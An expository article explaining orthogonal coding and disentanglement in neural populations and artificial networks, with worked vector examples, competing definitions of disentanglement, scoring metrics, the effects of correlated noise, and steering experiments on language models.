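# Orthogonal Subspaces and Disentanglement in Neural Networks and Brains

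## Factors, directions and subspaces

Orthogonal coding is the proposal that a population of units, in an artificial neural network or a brain, should encode different pieces of information along perpendicular, or orthogonal, directions, so that each can change without disturbing the others. An artificial network is a stack of layers, and each unit in a layer computes one number from the numbers in the layer before. A brain area is a set of neurons that fire electrical pulses at varying rates. Layers and brain areas often have to carry several pieces of information at once. A layer that processes a photograph may carry an object's shape and position, and a mouse's auditory cortex may carry the sound now playing and a trace of the last one. In machine learning, orthogonal coding is close to disentanglement, which is roughly the aim of giving each aspect of the data its own part of the representation.

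"Direction" has an exact meaning here, and school arithmetic is enough to explain it.

### From activity to direction

Suppose three neurons respond to a tone with 13, 13 and 10 pulses per second. The list (13, 13, 10) is a vector, or a point in a space with three axes, one per neuron. This vector is the population's representation of the tone. With 500 neurons the space has 500 axes, but the arithmetic is the same. The same arithmetic applies to the units in a layer of an artificial network, and *Neural population geometry* (2021) uses one "neural state space" for both cases. Experimenters can read every unit of an artificial layer exactly, but an electrode records a noisy sample of a brain area's neurons, so neuroscientists usually average over many repetitions of the same trial.

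A factor of variation is one aspect of the data that can change while the others stay fixed. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gives the example of an image, which results from light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of their surfaces. None of these can be read from a single pixel. For a tone, two factors might be its pitch (high or low) and the side it comes from.

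The direction for pitch is the population's average response to high tones minus its average response to low tones. This difference is again a list with one entry per neuron, but it makes more sense as an arrow than as a point, because it points the way the activity moves when the tone goes from low to high. *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* uses this method in mice that heard one of two tones before a possible whisker touch. The researchers averaged the activity for each tone over the last 200 milliseconds of a waiting period, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the arrow to length one. They used only a fifth of the trials for this, leaving the rest for testing the direction.

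Researchers can also find a direction by training a classifier. In *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations*, Libby and Buschman trained one to distinguish the responses of mouse auditory cortex to two chords. The classifier divides the space with a flat surface, one chord on each side, and they used the direction perpendicular to that surface as the "encoding axis" for the pair. People who study language models do much the same and call it linear probing. According to *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), the direction a probe learns approximates a difference of averages, so the two methods often give similar directions.

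### Three units, two factors

Take three units that all sit at 10 on average. A high tone adds (1, 2, 2) to their activity and a low tone subtracts it. A sound from the right adds (2, 1, −2) and a sound from the left subtracts it. That gives four possible sounds:

| Sound | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Pitch readout | Side readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, right | 13 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| high, left | 9 | 11 | 14 | 3 | −3 |
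| low, right | 11 | 9 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| low, left | 7 | 7 | 10 | −3 | −3 |

The last two columns need some explaining. The **dot product** of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the pitch and side directions it is

(1 × 2) + (2 × 1) + (2 × −2) = 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

The dot product also determines the **angle** θ between two vectors, since it equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of θ. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is 3 for both directions here. If the dot product of the two directions is zero, the cosine is zero and they are at right angles. If the side direction were (2, 2, 1), the dot product would be 8, the cosine 8/9 and the angle about 27 degrees. The angle does not depend on the vectors' lengths. Dive into Deep Learning's *Geometry and Linear Algebraic Operations* compares a photograph with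 a copy at a tenth of the brightness. Their pixel values are far apart, but the angle between the two images is zero.

To **project** a point onto a direction is to measure how far along that direction the point lies. The projection is the dot product of the point with the direction scaled to length one, which turns (1, 2, 2) into (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). For the high tone from the right, the activity minus its average is (3, 3, 0), and the projection is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. For the high tone from the left, it is (−1, 1, 4), and the projection is −1/3 + 2/3 + 8/3 = 3. The two sounds have the same pitch value even though their unit activities differ a good deal.

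A projection of this kind is a **linear readout**, a weighted sum of activities. Experimenters are not the only ones who can compute it. A unit in the next layer also begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, and neurons are often modeled, in simplified form, as doing the same. A single weighted sum can be enough to predict behavior. In *A midbrain-thalamus-cortex circuit reorganizes cortical dynamics to initiate movement*, Inagaki, Chen and colleagues (2022) recorded from the motor cortex of mice that had to wait for a cue before licking left or right. They subtracted the average activity on left trials from that on right trials and projected the population's activity onto this difference. The resulting number predicted the direction of the lick one second before the movement.

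The subtraction recipe works in the example. The high tones average (11, 12, 12) and the low tones average (9, 8, 8), so the difference is (2, 4, 4), which points the same way as the pitch direction, (1, 2, 2). But this depends on the choice of sounds. If the experimenter had played high tones only from the right and low tones only from the left, the difference would have been (6, 6, 0), which mixes pitch and side, even though the units would have responded to each sound exactly as before. Libby and Buschman guarded against this kind of bias by training their classifiers on equal numbers of each type of sequence.

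The example uses the same arrow for both the direction activity moves when a factor changes and the weights that recover the factor. Ostojic and Fusi (2023) distinguish the two in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*. In a linear network, the input weights set the direction in which an input pushes the activity, and the readout weights set the direction the output is sensitive to. These directions can differ, and they generally should when the factors are not at right angles.

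### Subspaces

All the patterns made by adding a multiple of the pitch direction to a multiple of the side direction form a plane. Such a set is a **subspace**, and its dimension is the number of independent directions needed to build it. With three units, there is one more direction perpendicular to both, (2, −2, 1). Adding it to the activity for the high tone from the right gives (15, 11, 11), and both readouts still give 3. Ostojic and Fusi describe activity along directions like this as "private" to the layer, since it does not affect the outputs.

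A factor with more than two values generally needs a subspace rather than a single direction. *Joint encoding of stimulus and decision in monkey primary visual cortex* examines three visual stimuli and a yes-or-no decision about whether a stimulus matched. The average responses to three stimuli generally form a triangle, which needs a plane, while the averages for two decisions need only a line. The study therefore looked for a two-dimensional stimulus subspace and a one-dimensional decision subspace. In the stimulus subspace, responses clustered by stimulus, while those from match and non-match trials overlapped completely.

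Two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. A wall and a floor meet at a right angle but are not orthogonal subspaces, because they share the line where they meet, and a direction cannot be perpendicular to itself. Two orthogonal planes need at least four dimensions. Brown University's linear algebra notes include a proof that mutually orthogonal (non-zero) vectors are always linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, so a population of *n* units can have at most *n* such directions.

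### Orthogonal directions do not need separate neurons

Every unit in the table changes with both pitch and side, so perpendicular coding does not require a separate group of neurons for each. Unit 3 gives 10 for both the high tone from the right and the low tone from the left, so its response alone cannot distinguish these sounds, even though they differ in both pitch and side. Pitch and side are separated only in the activity of the population as a whole.

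In a second population, unit 1 moves up or down by 3 with pitch, unit 2 does the same with side, and unit 3 never changes. The directions are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0). They too are orthogonal, and both readout columns are unchanged. The second code is the first one rotated. Ostojic and Fusi distinguish *geometry*, the arrangement of the points, which rotation preserves, from *modularity*, which concerns whether neurons fall into groups with similar responses. If each factor has its own neurons, the directions must be orthogonal, because every product in the dot product contains a zero, but directions can also be orthogonal when factors share neurons.

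Neural recordings support this. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment on a touch area of the monkey cortex, in which a faithful copy of the stimulus and a more abstract, categorical version of it occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces. When the experimenters mapped the neurons by the similarity of their responses, they found a continuum with no distinct clusters. Such maps can make real clusters look continuous, but the experimenters checked that the result held under different settings. A study of premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, also found nearly orthogonal subspaces and no distinct clusters of neurons.

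The term *distributed* code has two meanings. In neuroscience it usually means, as above, that each factor involves many neurons. Bengio and colleagues instead contrast it with a one-hot code, in which a single active unit represents each whole input. Ten on-off units can distinguish only ten inputs in a one-hot code, but up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if they vary independently. In this second sense, even the code with one unit for pitch and one for side is distributed, because the two units can vary independently.

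### When a factor is not a direction

So far the example has assumed that each factor corresponds to a straight line through the space. For artificial networks, this assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the appeal of this hypothesis partly to a 2013 observation about word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

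The hypothesis that a single direction represents each factor holds for many factors and fails for others. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which makes sense because the week repeats. The circle lies in a plane, so the day of the week still has a subspace, but one direction is not enough to represent the day.

A probe may also fail because of the factor the experimenter chose. One team trained probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Probes that predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. When the team instead had them predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The same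 surely applies to claims about orthogonality, since an angle is defined by two directions.

### Encoders, decoders and latent variables

Much of the machine-learning work on separating factors uses networks with two halves. An **encoder** turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers, usually a short one, and a **decoder** turns that list back into an image. Each number in the list is a **latent variable**, which the model uses to account for the data but which is not itself measured. Training adjusts both halves until the decoder's output resembles the original input. If both halves are linear, the result is essentially principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most.

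Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the **variational autoencoder** (VAE) in 2013. Its encoder produces a range of plausible values for each latent variable, and its decoder works from a value drawn at random from that range. Training penalises ranges that differ too much from a standard bell curve. Researchers hope that one latent variable will end up controlling only an object's position, for example, and another only its size.

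The axes for a list of latent variables are orthogonal by construction, as they are for any list of numbers, but the changes these variables cause in the decoder's output may not be orthogonal.

The first of three questions is whether orthogonal directions separate factors better than directions that are merely different. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a strong answer in its title. The second is which training methods can impose orthogonality, and whether networks develop it without them. The third is whether evidence from brains supports the idea. In Quanta Magazine's *The Brain ‘Rotates’ Memories to Save Them From New Sensations*, Alexandra Libby wondered whether networks that have to multitask might benefit from an arrangement like the one in the mouse cortex. Supporting that idea would require that the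 recordings have been interpreted correctly, and that the reasons orthogonal coding suits a brain also apply to artificial networks.

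## What disentanglement means, and how it differs from orthogonality and independence

Researchers have called representations "disentangled" for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with right angles. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) noted that the field had no agreed definition, and *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) still found none. "Orthogonal" also has at least three meanings in the same literature.

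### The informal definition

Bengio and colleagues described disentanglement without a formula. They observed that the factors behind real data "tend to change independently of each other in the input distribution", and they wanted a representation that keeps those factors separate. In a video of people, the factors might be each person's identity, action and pose relative to the camera. A face recogniser that is invariant to pose discards pose information, whereas a disentangled representation keeps both identity and pose. Bengio and colleagues preferred to keep both because engineers often cannot tell in advance which factors will matter for a later task.

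This leaves open what it takes to keep factors apart. According to Almudévar and Ortega, some authors require that changing one unit corresponds to a change in one factor, while others require that changing one factor changes only one unit. A representation can meet one requirement without meeting the other. If three units give an object's x, y and z position, and position counts as one factor, each unit concerns only that factor, but moving the object diagonally changes all three units, so only the first requirement is met. If a single unit carries both shape and size, changing the shape changes only that unit, but the unit mixes two factors, so only the second requirement is met.

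In 2018 two research groups independently proposed listing the desired properties separately. **Modularity** means each unit carries at most one factor. (Ostojic and Fusi use the same word for neurons that fall into groups.) **Compactness** means each factor occupies only one unit, and **explicitness** means the representation as a whole retains the factors' values. A code that is both modular and compact has **axis alignment**, which means every factor has one unit to itself. Bengio and colleagues asked for less than this, suggesting that some factors, such as an object's position in space, should get a group of units.

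### The symmetry-based definition

Higgins and colleagues start from changes to the world. Their example is a grid with one object, which can move horizontally or vertically and can change colour in steps around a colour wheel. If it leaves the grid at one edge, it comes back at the opposite edge. The horizontal moves form a group, a set of transformations in which any two combine into another and each has an inverse. The vertical moves and the colour changes also form groups, and the full group is the product of all three, G = Gx × Gy × Gc.

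Let f(w) be the representation of a world state w. The representation is disentangled, relative to this way of splitting up G, if it meets three conditions:

1. Each transformation g of the world has a counterpart that acts on the representation, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w). Moving the object and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the counterpart of the move.
2. The representation space splits into subspaces, Z = Zx ⊕ Zy ⊕ Zc.
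3. Horizontal moves change only the part in Zx, vertical moves only the part in Zy, and colour changes only the part in Zc.

The symbol ⊕ denotes a direct sum, which means that every vector in Z can be written in exactly one way as a sum of one vector from each subspace. A subspace can have any number of dimensions and does not have to line up with the units. The subspaces also do not have to be at right angles, because the definition does not include a dot product, which is needed to define angles. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are about 53 degrees apart, but every point in the plane is still a unique sum of multiples of them.

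Later papers sometimes miss this. Sadok, Leglaive and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and controlling the source-filter representation of speech with a variational autoencoder*, credit Higgins and colleagues with a definition in terms of orthogonal subspaces. Their own model nearly meets that stricter condition. They trained a VAE with 16 latent variables on about 25 hours of speech, then gave it synthetic sounds in which only the pitch or only one of three vocal-tract resonances varied. Pitch occupied a four-dimensional subspace, and the resonances occupied subspaces of one, three and three dimensions. Every dot product between unit-length directions from different subspaces was below 0.13 in size, except for one of −0.21. Skenderi, Capogrosso and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangled Latent Spaces Facilitate Data-Driven Auxiliary Learning*, also speak of orthogonal subspaces, although they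 formally require only that two subspaces share nothing but the zero vector. Their training method then pushes each subspace to use entries that the others leave at zero, which does make the subspaces orthogonal.

The symmetry-based definition does not specify how to split the group. If only horizontal position x and colour c vary, with the same number of steps for each, the more natural split is into "move right" and "change colour". However, "move right" and "move right while changing colour" can also be combined to produce every possible change. A representation that is disentangled relative to this second split has one subspace for c and another for x − c, which people would not normally call a factor. Higgins and colleagues accept that unnatural splits exist and hope that agents can discover natural ones by acting in the world.

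Some factors that intuitively seem separate are not. Rotating an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result if the order is reversed. Rotations about the three axes are therefore not separate factors, and a disentangled representation needs a single subspace for all of them.

### Definitions that allow dependent factors

Factors in real data are usually correlated. In Almudévar and Ortega's example, a unit that encodes the shape of a banana also predicts the colour yellow. If a modular unit must carry no information about other factors, no unit can be both modular and fully informative about shape. Shape and colour in a realistic bowl of fruit also could not count as disentangled under the definition in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024), because it requires the data's probability density to be a product of one-dimensional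 densities, each with its own latent variable.

A causal definition of disentanglement allows features to be correlated. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) adopts one from Suter and colleagues (2019), which requires the dimensions of a representation to correspond to features that can generate the data and do not cause one another. For example, if the same genes influence two features of an animal, those features may be correlated but can still be disentangled. The drawback is that we have to know what causes what, which we generally cannot learn from correlations alone.

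*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) proposes a condition that depends only on which combinations of values can occur. Factors have "factorised support" if every possible value of one can occur with every possible value of the others, however rarely. Independent factors always meet this condition, but factors that meet it need not be independent. For example, strawberries can be almost always red, as long as yellow ones are possible. The condition fails if any combination is impossible.

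Almudévar and Ortega's own proposal uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing one variable tells about another. Let X be the input, Y a factor and Z the part of the representation assigned to that factor. They require

I(Z; X | Y) = 0 and I(Y; X | Z) = 0,

where the bar means "given that we already know". The first equation makes Z *minimal*: once we know that the fruit is banana-shaped, Z tells us nothing more about the picture, including its colour. The second makes Z *sufficient*: once we know Z, the picture tells us nothing more about the shape. The banana unit can pass both tests even though it predicts yellow.

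This definition seems the best of the three for dependent factors, since it allows correlation and doesn't require a causal diagram. But it doesn't constrain the form of the code. Any reversible scrambling of Z leaves the mutual information unchanged, so a factor can be perfectly disentangled in this sense even if no weighted sum of activities recovers it.

### Three things called orthogonality

So far, "orthogonal" has described directions in activity space that are at right angles, such as the arrows for pitch and side.

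Statisticians also call features orthogonal when they are uncorrelated over a dataset. Each feature can be written as a list of its values, one per example, with the list's average subtracted from every value. The correlation between two features is the cosine of the angle between their lists, so uncorrelated features are at right angles. But this angle is in a space with one axis per example instead of one per unit, and a different dataset can change it without any change to the network.

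Other work is about right angles between the columns of the decoder Jacobian. Each column lists how much each output changes per unit of a small change in one latent variable. For example, a decoder might draw three pixels, with the first latent variable brightening pixels 1 and 2 and the second brightening pixels 2 and 3. The columns are then (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with a dot product of 1 and an angle of 60 degrees. The two variables' effects overlap at pixel 2, even if the variables are statistically independent.

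For most decoders the columns vary from point to point, so researchers average over many points. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) gives a score for two variables x and y:

1 − |gxy| / (|gxx| + |gyy|),

where gxy is the dot product of the two columns, and gxx and gyy are their squared lengths. The three-pixel decoder scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and perpendicular columns score 1. The score needs some care, because it also depends on the lengths. Two parallel columns with lengths 1 and 10 score about 0.90, although they could hardly be less orthogonal.

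Perpendicular Jacobian columns usually don't stay perpendicular when the latent variables are rotated. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the columns (2, 0) and (0, 1) into (2, 1)/√2 and (−2, 1)/√2, whose dot product is −1.5. They would have stayed perpendicular only if their lengths were equal. This matters for the linear VAE that *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* analyses, because its best decoder has perpendicular columns that are fixed except for their order and signs. Those columns may still not correspond to the true factors.

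### Cases that pull the notions apart

In the table below, pitch and side are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. All hues are equally common and independent of brightness.

| Code | Factor directions at right angles? | Units uncorrelated? | Factors independent? | One unit per factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height on unit 1, weight on unit 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Pitch along (1, 0), side along (0.6, 0.8) | no | no | yes | no |
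| Pitch and side on one unit each, then rotated by 45° | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hue on units 1 and 2, brightness on unit 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose that height and weight follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.6, and that a code represents them on perpendicular axes. Moving along the height axis then leaves the weight reading unchanged. But tall people are still heavier on average, so the height unit carries about 0.32 bits of information about weight. The code is disentangled under Almudévar and Ortega's definition, but not under definitions that require independence.

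**Oblique axes.** With pitch p and side s, the two units' activities are p + 0.6s and 0.8s. The factors are independent, but the activities have a correlation of 0.51. The code satisfies the symmetry-based definition, because flipping the pitch changes only the part along (1, 0). It also loses no information, since unit 1 minus 0.75 times unit 2 gives p exactly.

A code with pitch on unit 1 and side on unit 2 is fully disentangled. A rigid rotation by 45 degrees changes the activities to (p − s)/√2 and (p + s)/√2. The pitch and side directions are still perpendicular, but each unit now mixes both factors. The units are also uncorrelated, since their product is (p² − s²)/2, which averages to zero. But they are not independent, because whenever one is active the other is zero.

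Hues form a circle, like the days of the week, so they need a plane. On a single unit, two nearly identical reds can end up at opposite ends of the scale. Higgins and colleagues lost the circle this way when they trained a VAE on their grid world and it gave colour only one latent variable. Two units can hold the hue angle h as (cos h, sin h), and each step around the wheel then rotates the point by a fixed angle. Higgins and colleagues call a representation *linear* disentangled if every transformation acts by a matrix, as this rotation does. The hue plane is perpendicular to the brightness axis, so the two factors are separated. The two hue units are uncorrelated, but they are dependent because their squares always add up to 1. This dependence is acceptable because the units jointly represent one factor.

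### When right angles do imply independence

For one kind of data, a right angle of a suitable sort is enough. Take two readouts with weights a and b, applied to the activity r. Let M be the covariance matrix of the activity, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together. The covariance of the two readouts is then

⟨a, b⟩ₘ = a · (Mb).

This works like a dot product that takes the data's spread into account. If it is zero, the readouts are uncorrelated. If the activity is also Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve in many dimensions, the readouts are independent, because uncorrelated weighted sums of jointly Gaussian variables always are. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to separate an image's content from its style. It chooses the style readouts from the subspace that is orthogonal, in this adjusted sense, to the content readouts.

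The oblique code shows how far the adjusted angle can differ from the ordinary one. Let p and s now be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The covariance matrix M has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The weights that recover pitch are a = (1, −0.75), and those that recover side are b = (0, 1.25). The ordinary angle between them is about 127 degrees. Mb is (0.6, 0.8), so the adjusted product a · (Mb) is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, as it should be for independent factors. The perpendicular weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each read one unit, have an adjusted product of 0.48, so their readouts are dependent.

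The adjusted angle equals the ordinary one when the activity varies equally in every direction. Even then, perpendicular readouts are guaranteed to be independent only if the data are Gaussian. The rotated code in the table has equal variance in every direction and its two units are perpendicular readouts, but the units are dependent because pitch and side each take only two values.

### Scores for disentanglement

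Most disentanglement scores require a dataset whose true factors are known. Almudévar and Ortega group these scores by method. Some hold one factor fixed while the others vary and check which unit stays steady. Others measure mutual information, and still others train predictors of the factors and check which units the predictors use.

The mutual information gap (MIG) is a common example. For each factor, it takes the difference between how much information the two most informative units carry about that factor, and divides it by the factor's total information. *GDLAM* (2026), which scores a model of robot movements against seven factors, explains that a small gap means the information "is smeared across multiple units". It reports MIG alongside modularity and DCI, a set of three scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*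 (2025) defines a unit's DCI disentanglement score as 1 minus the entropy of its importances for predicting each factor. A unit that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a unit that matters equally for all of them scores 0.

In the pitch-and-side code before the rotation, unit 1 has one bit of information about pitch and unit 2 has none, so the MIG is 1. After the rotation, each unit has half a bit about pitch and half a bit about side, so both gaps are zero and the MIG is too. The rotation loses no information and preserves every angle, but it lowers the score from the best possible value to the worst. The hue code also scores zero for hue, because its two units are equally informative.

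Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, demonstrated the same failure in larger synthetic codes. In one test, each of five factors was encoded in its own two of ten dimensions. A random rotation lowered the DCI disentanglement score from 0.99 to 0.21, while their own measure, importance-weighted orthogonality, stayed at 0.98. To compute it, they train networks to predict a factor from fewer and fewer dimensions, which reveals the factor's subspace and how much each direction in it matters. They then sum the squared cosines between the directions of two factors, weighted by importance, and subtract the result from 1.

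Trained models can have the same problem. In *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) held each factor fixed, varied everything else, and took the direction in which the latent code varied least as that factor's direction. They then computed the MIG along these directions instead of along the units. On 3D Shapes, a set of artificial images, the score of a VAE variant called AVAE rose from 0.08 to 0.67. The score of β-TCVAE, which is trained specifically for disentanglement, rose only from 0.40 to 0.46, so the ranking reversed. On a second dataset the gains were much smaller, with AVAE rising from 0.02 to 0.20.

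Saha and colleagues also found that AVAE's directions were almost perpendicular, and they argue that this explains its high score. That explanation doesn't quite hold in general, because their procedure would also give a perfect score to the oblique pitch-and-side code. With pitch fixed, the direction in which that code varies least is exactly the readout that recovers pitch. Right angles are expected in AVAE for a different reason. Its training makes the latent codes as a whole match a standard normal distribution, which has equal variance in every direction, so uncorrelated readouts must be perpendicular.

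Whether axis alignment matters in practice depends on what reads the code. Geyer and colleagues trained 2,160 VAEs and measured how well different classifiers could recover the factors from the models' codes. For logistic regression, which uses weighted sums, the correlation with performance ranged across six types of VAE from 0.44 to 0.88 for their orthogonality score and from 0.07 to 0.73 for DCI disentanglement. For random forests, which split the data on one unit at a time, DCI disentanglement was the more reliable predictor, as one would expect. For small neural networks, the orthogonality score was mostly the better predictor, but both scores correlated negatively with performance for β-TCVAE. These are correlations across trained models, so they do not show that making a code more orthogonal would improve it.

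Anyone who has labels for the factors can rotate an orthogonal code until it lines up with the units. This is much harder without labels, because a standard multidimensional Gaussian looks the same after any rotation. Locatello and colleagues developed this ambiguity into an impossibility theorem.

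## Why orthogonal directions are easier to read, and when they are not needed

A readout can separate two factors whose directions are not at right angles if it corrects for their overlap, as in the oblique code for pitch and side. Orthogonal directions are easier to read because they don't need this correction, which amplifies noise.

### The cost of a smaller angle

Suppose a population stores a value *a* along a direction u and a value *b* along a direction v. Both directions have length one, and the angle between them is θ. The activity is

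r = *a*u + *b*v + noise,

where the noise has the same variance, σ², in every direction. The dot product of u with itself is 1, and its dot product with v is cos θ. Reading the activity with u therefore gives

u · r = *a* + *b* cos θ + noise.

The middle term is the interference. To remove it, the weights have to be perpendicular to v but still have a dot product of 1 with u. The shortest weights that meet both conditions are

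w = (u − v cos θ) / sin² θ.

Now w · r is *a* plus noise, whatever *b* is. This works for any two directions that are not parallel, but the noise depends on the angle between them. The noise in a weighted sum has variance σ² times the squared length of the weights, which for w is σ²/sin² θ. The corrected readout can use only the part of u that is perpendicular to v. Because that part has length sin θ, the readout has to amplify it to recover *a*, and this amplifies the noise too.

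| Angle | Share of *b* that leaks into an uncorrected reading of *a* | Noise variance of the corrected reading |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | σ² |
| 84° | 0.10 | 1.01σ² |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.33σ² |
| 30° | 0.87 | 4σ² |
| 10° | 0.98 | 33σ² |

The oblique pitch-and-side code, at 53 degrees, has a factor of 1.56. In regression, statisticians call this quantity the variance inflation factor.

At moderate angles the correction adds little noise, but it isn't always worth making. The uncorrected reading has an average squared error of σ² plus cos² θ times the average of *b*², so correcting helps only if the average of *b*² is greater than σ²/sin² θ. At 30 degrees, *b*² has to average more than four times the noise variance for the correction to help.

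Classification depends even less on orthogonality. If *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1, then without noise the uncorrected reading has the same sign as *a* at every angle except 0 and 180 degrees. The margin for error does shrink as the directions approach parallel, from 0.5 at 60 degrees to only 0.015 at 10 degrees. If a probe recovers two factors perfectly, their directions must therefore differ, but they may be far from perpendicular.

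Orthogonal directions have a second advantage, which may matter more in a system that keeps learning. The corrected weights for *a* depend on v, so the readout for *a* needs new weights if learning moves v or adds a third factor whose direction overlaps with u. When all the directions are orthogonal, each readout depends only on its own direction.

### Correlated noise changes which angle counts

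The derivation applies when noise is equal in every direction, but neurons often share noise. If N is the noise's covariance matrix, the best readout for *a* removes *b* without losing accuracy when u · (N⁻¹v) = 0, rather than when u · v = 0.

Suppose two units each have noise variance 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. If pitch is on unit 1 and side is on unit 2, the only readout of pitch that excludes side is unit 1 itself, with a noise variance of 1. If the side direction is instead about (0.62, 0.78), which is 51 degrees from the pitch direction, subtracting 0.8 times unit 2 from unit 1 removes side. The subtraction also cancels much of the noise the units share, so the variance falls to 0.36. The oblique code is therefore better than the perpendicular one for reading pitch, but worse for reading side, where the variance rises from 1 to 1.64.

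Recordings from animals confirm that the alignment of the noise matters. According to *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways*, a population carries less information when the noise correlations between neurons have the same sign as the correlations in their responses to stimuli, and more when the signs are opposite. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* reports that readouts were less accurate when their weights ignored correlated noise, and that the loss grew with the number of neurons. *Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish* found that the variation between trials was largely orthogonal to the directions that distinguished six visual stimuli. Such noise does little harm because a readout can avoid it. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* explains that the harmful noise is the kind that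 looks exactly like a change in the stimulus.

Researchers who study language models also adjust the angle, though for a different reason. The linear representation hypothesis is sometimes stated with a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary separately should be orthogonal. Any set of linearly independent directions is orthogonal under some inner product, so the claim is testable only if the inner product is chosen without looking at the concepts' angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) defined its inner product with the inverse of a covariance matrix and compared 31 bilingual concept pairs in the model Qwen-3-4B. Most pairs with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions followed known relationships between languages, so they were probably not random error.

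### Changing one factor without disturbing another

Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule that two features can change independently only if their directions are orthogonal. This rule holds for an uncorrected reading of *b*, which changes by δ cos θ when an amount δ is added along u. The corrected reading doesn't change, so the directions don't need to be orthogonal if the later layers have learned the corrected weights.

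Orthogonality isn't sufficient to keep two signals separate either, because later layers are nonlinear. Many networks rescale a layer's activity to a fixed length before passing it on. Suppose signals *a* and *b* lie along perpendicular directions, and the fixed length is one. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0, the rescaled value of *a* is 1. If *b* rises to 4, the original length becomes 5 and the rescaled value of *a* drops to 0.6. A later unit can also combine the two signals, for example by responding only to high tones from the right. A network that has to act on combinations of factors needs units like this.

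In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested steering on ordinary concepts. They generated sentences labeled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They found features with sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Most features were informative about only one concept, so they scored well for disentanglement.

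The researchers then took the feature that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its maximum activity, and used probes on the final layer to measure what changed. Each feature strengthened its own concept but also shifted unrelated ones. The intended effect averaged between 0.25 and 0.84 times the sum of the unintended effects, depending on the model and the autoencoder. That sum covers seven to nine other concept values, so a typical side effect was smaller than the intended one. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may also push activity outside the range that later layers normally handle.

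When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the effect on the target concept was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. This shows that interactions between the steered features don't explain the side effects. Mueller and colleagues take it as evidence that the features occupy separate subspaces, but that doesn't follow, because effects in a linear system add up at any angle between the feature directions, even 10 degrees.

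A more likely explanation is that the direction that best detects a concept is not always the one that controls it. *Parasite Features* (2026) separates directions that discriminate between inputs from directions that steer outputs, and proposes two conditions that should generally make them independent. The two features must be unrelated in the training data, as with a subject's gender and a verb's number, and moving along the first direction must not shift the decision boundary set by the second. The second condition depends on what the model computes, so measuring an angle can't establish it. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, likewise measures the overlap between concept directions separately from how stable one concept remains when another is removed.

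Stronger edits may simply have more side effects. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of finding a direction that turns one concept into another in Llama 3.1 8B. The most effective scored 0.56 for producing the intended change, but it spoiled 21 percent of previously correct answers about a third concept. The least effective scored 0.16 and spoiled 6 percent. This was a hard test because the third concept always came from the same level of the same hierarchy as the other two.

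Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) changed the angles between features, which none of the experiments above did. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, they trained sparse autoencoders with different penalties on the squared dot products between features, inserted each one halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. They then took 30 word problems and swapped the feature for one man's name with the feature for another, for a total of 3,960 tests. The new name appeared in the answer about 62.2 percent of the time without a penalty and 74.9 percent with the strongest penalty. The model's accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

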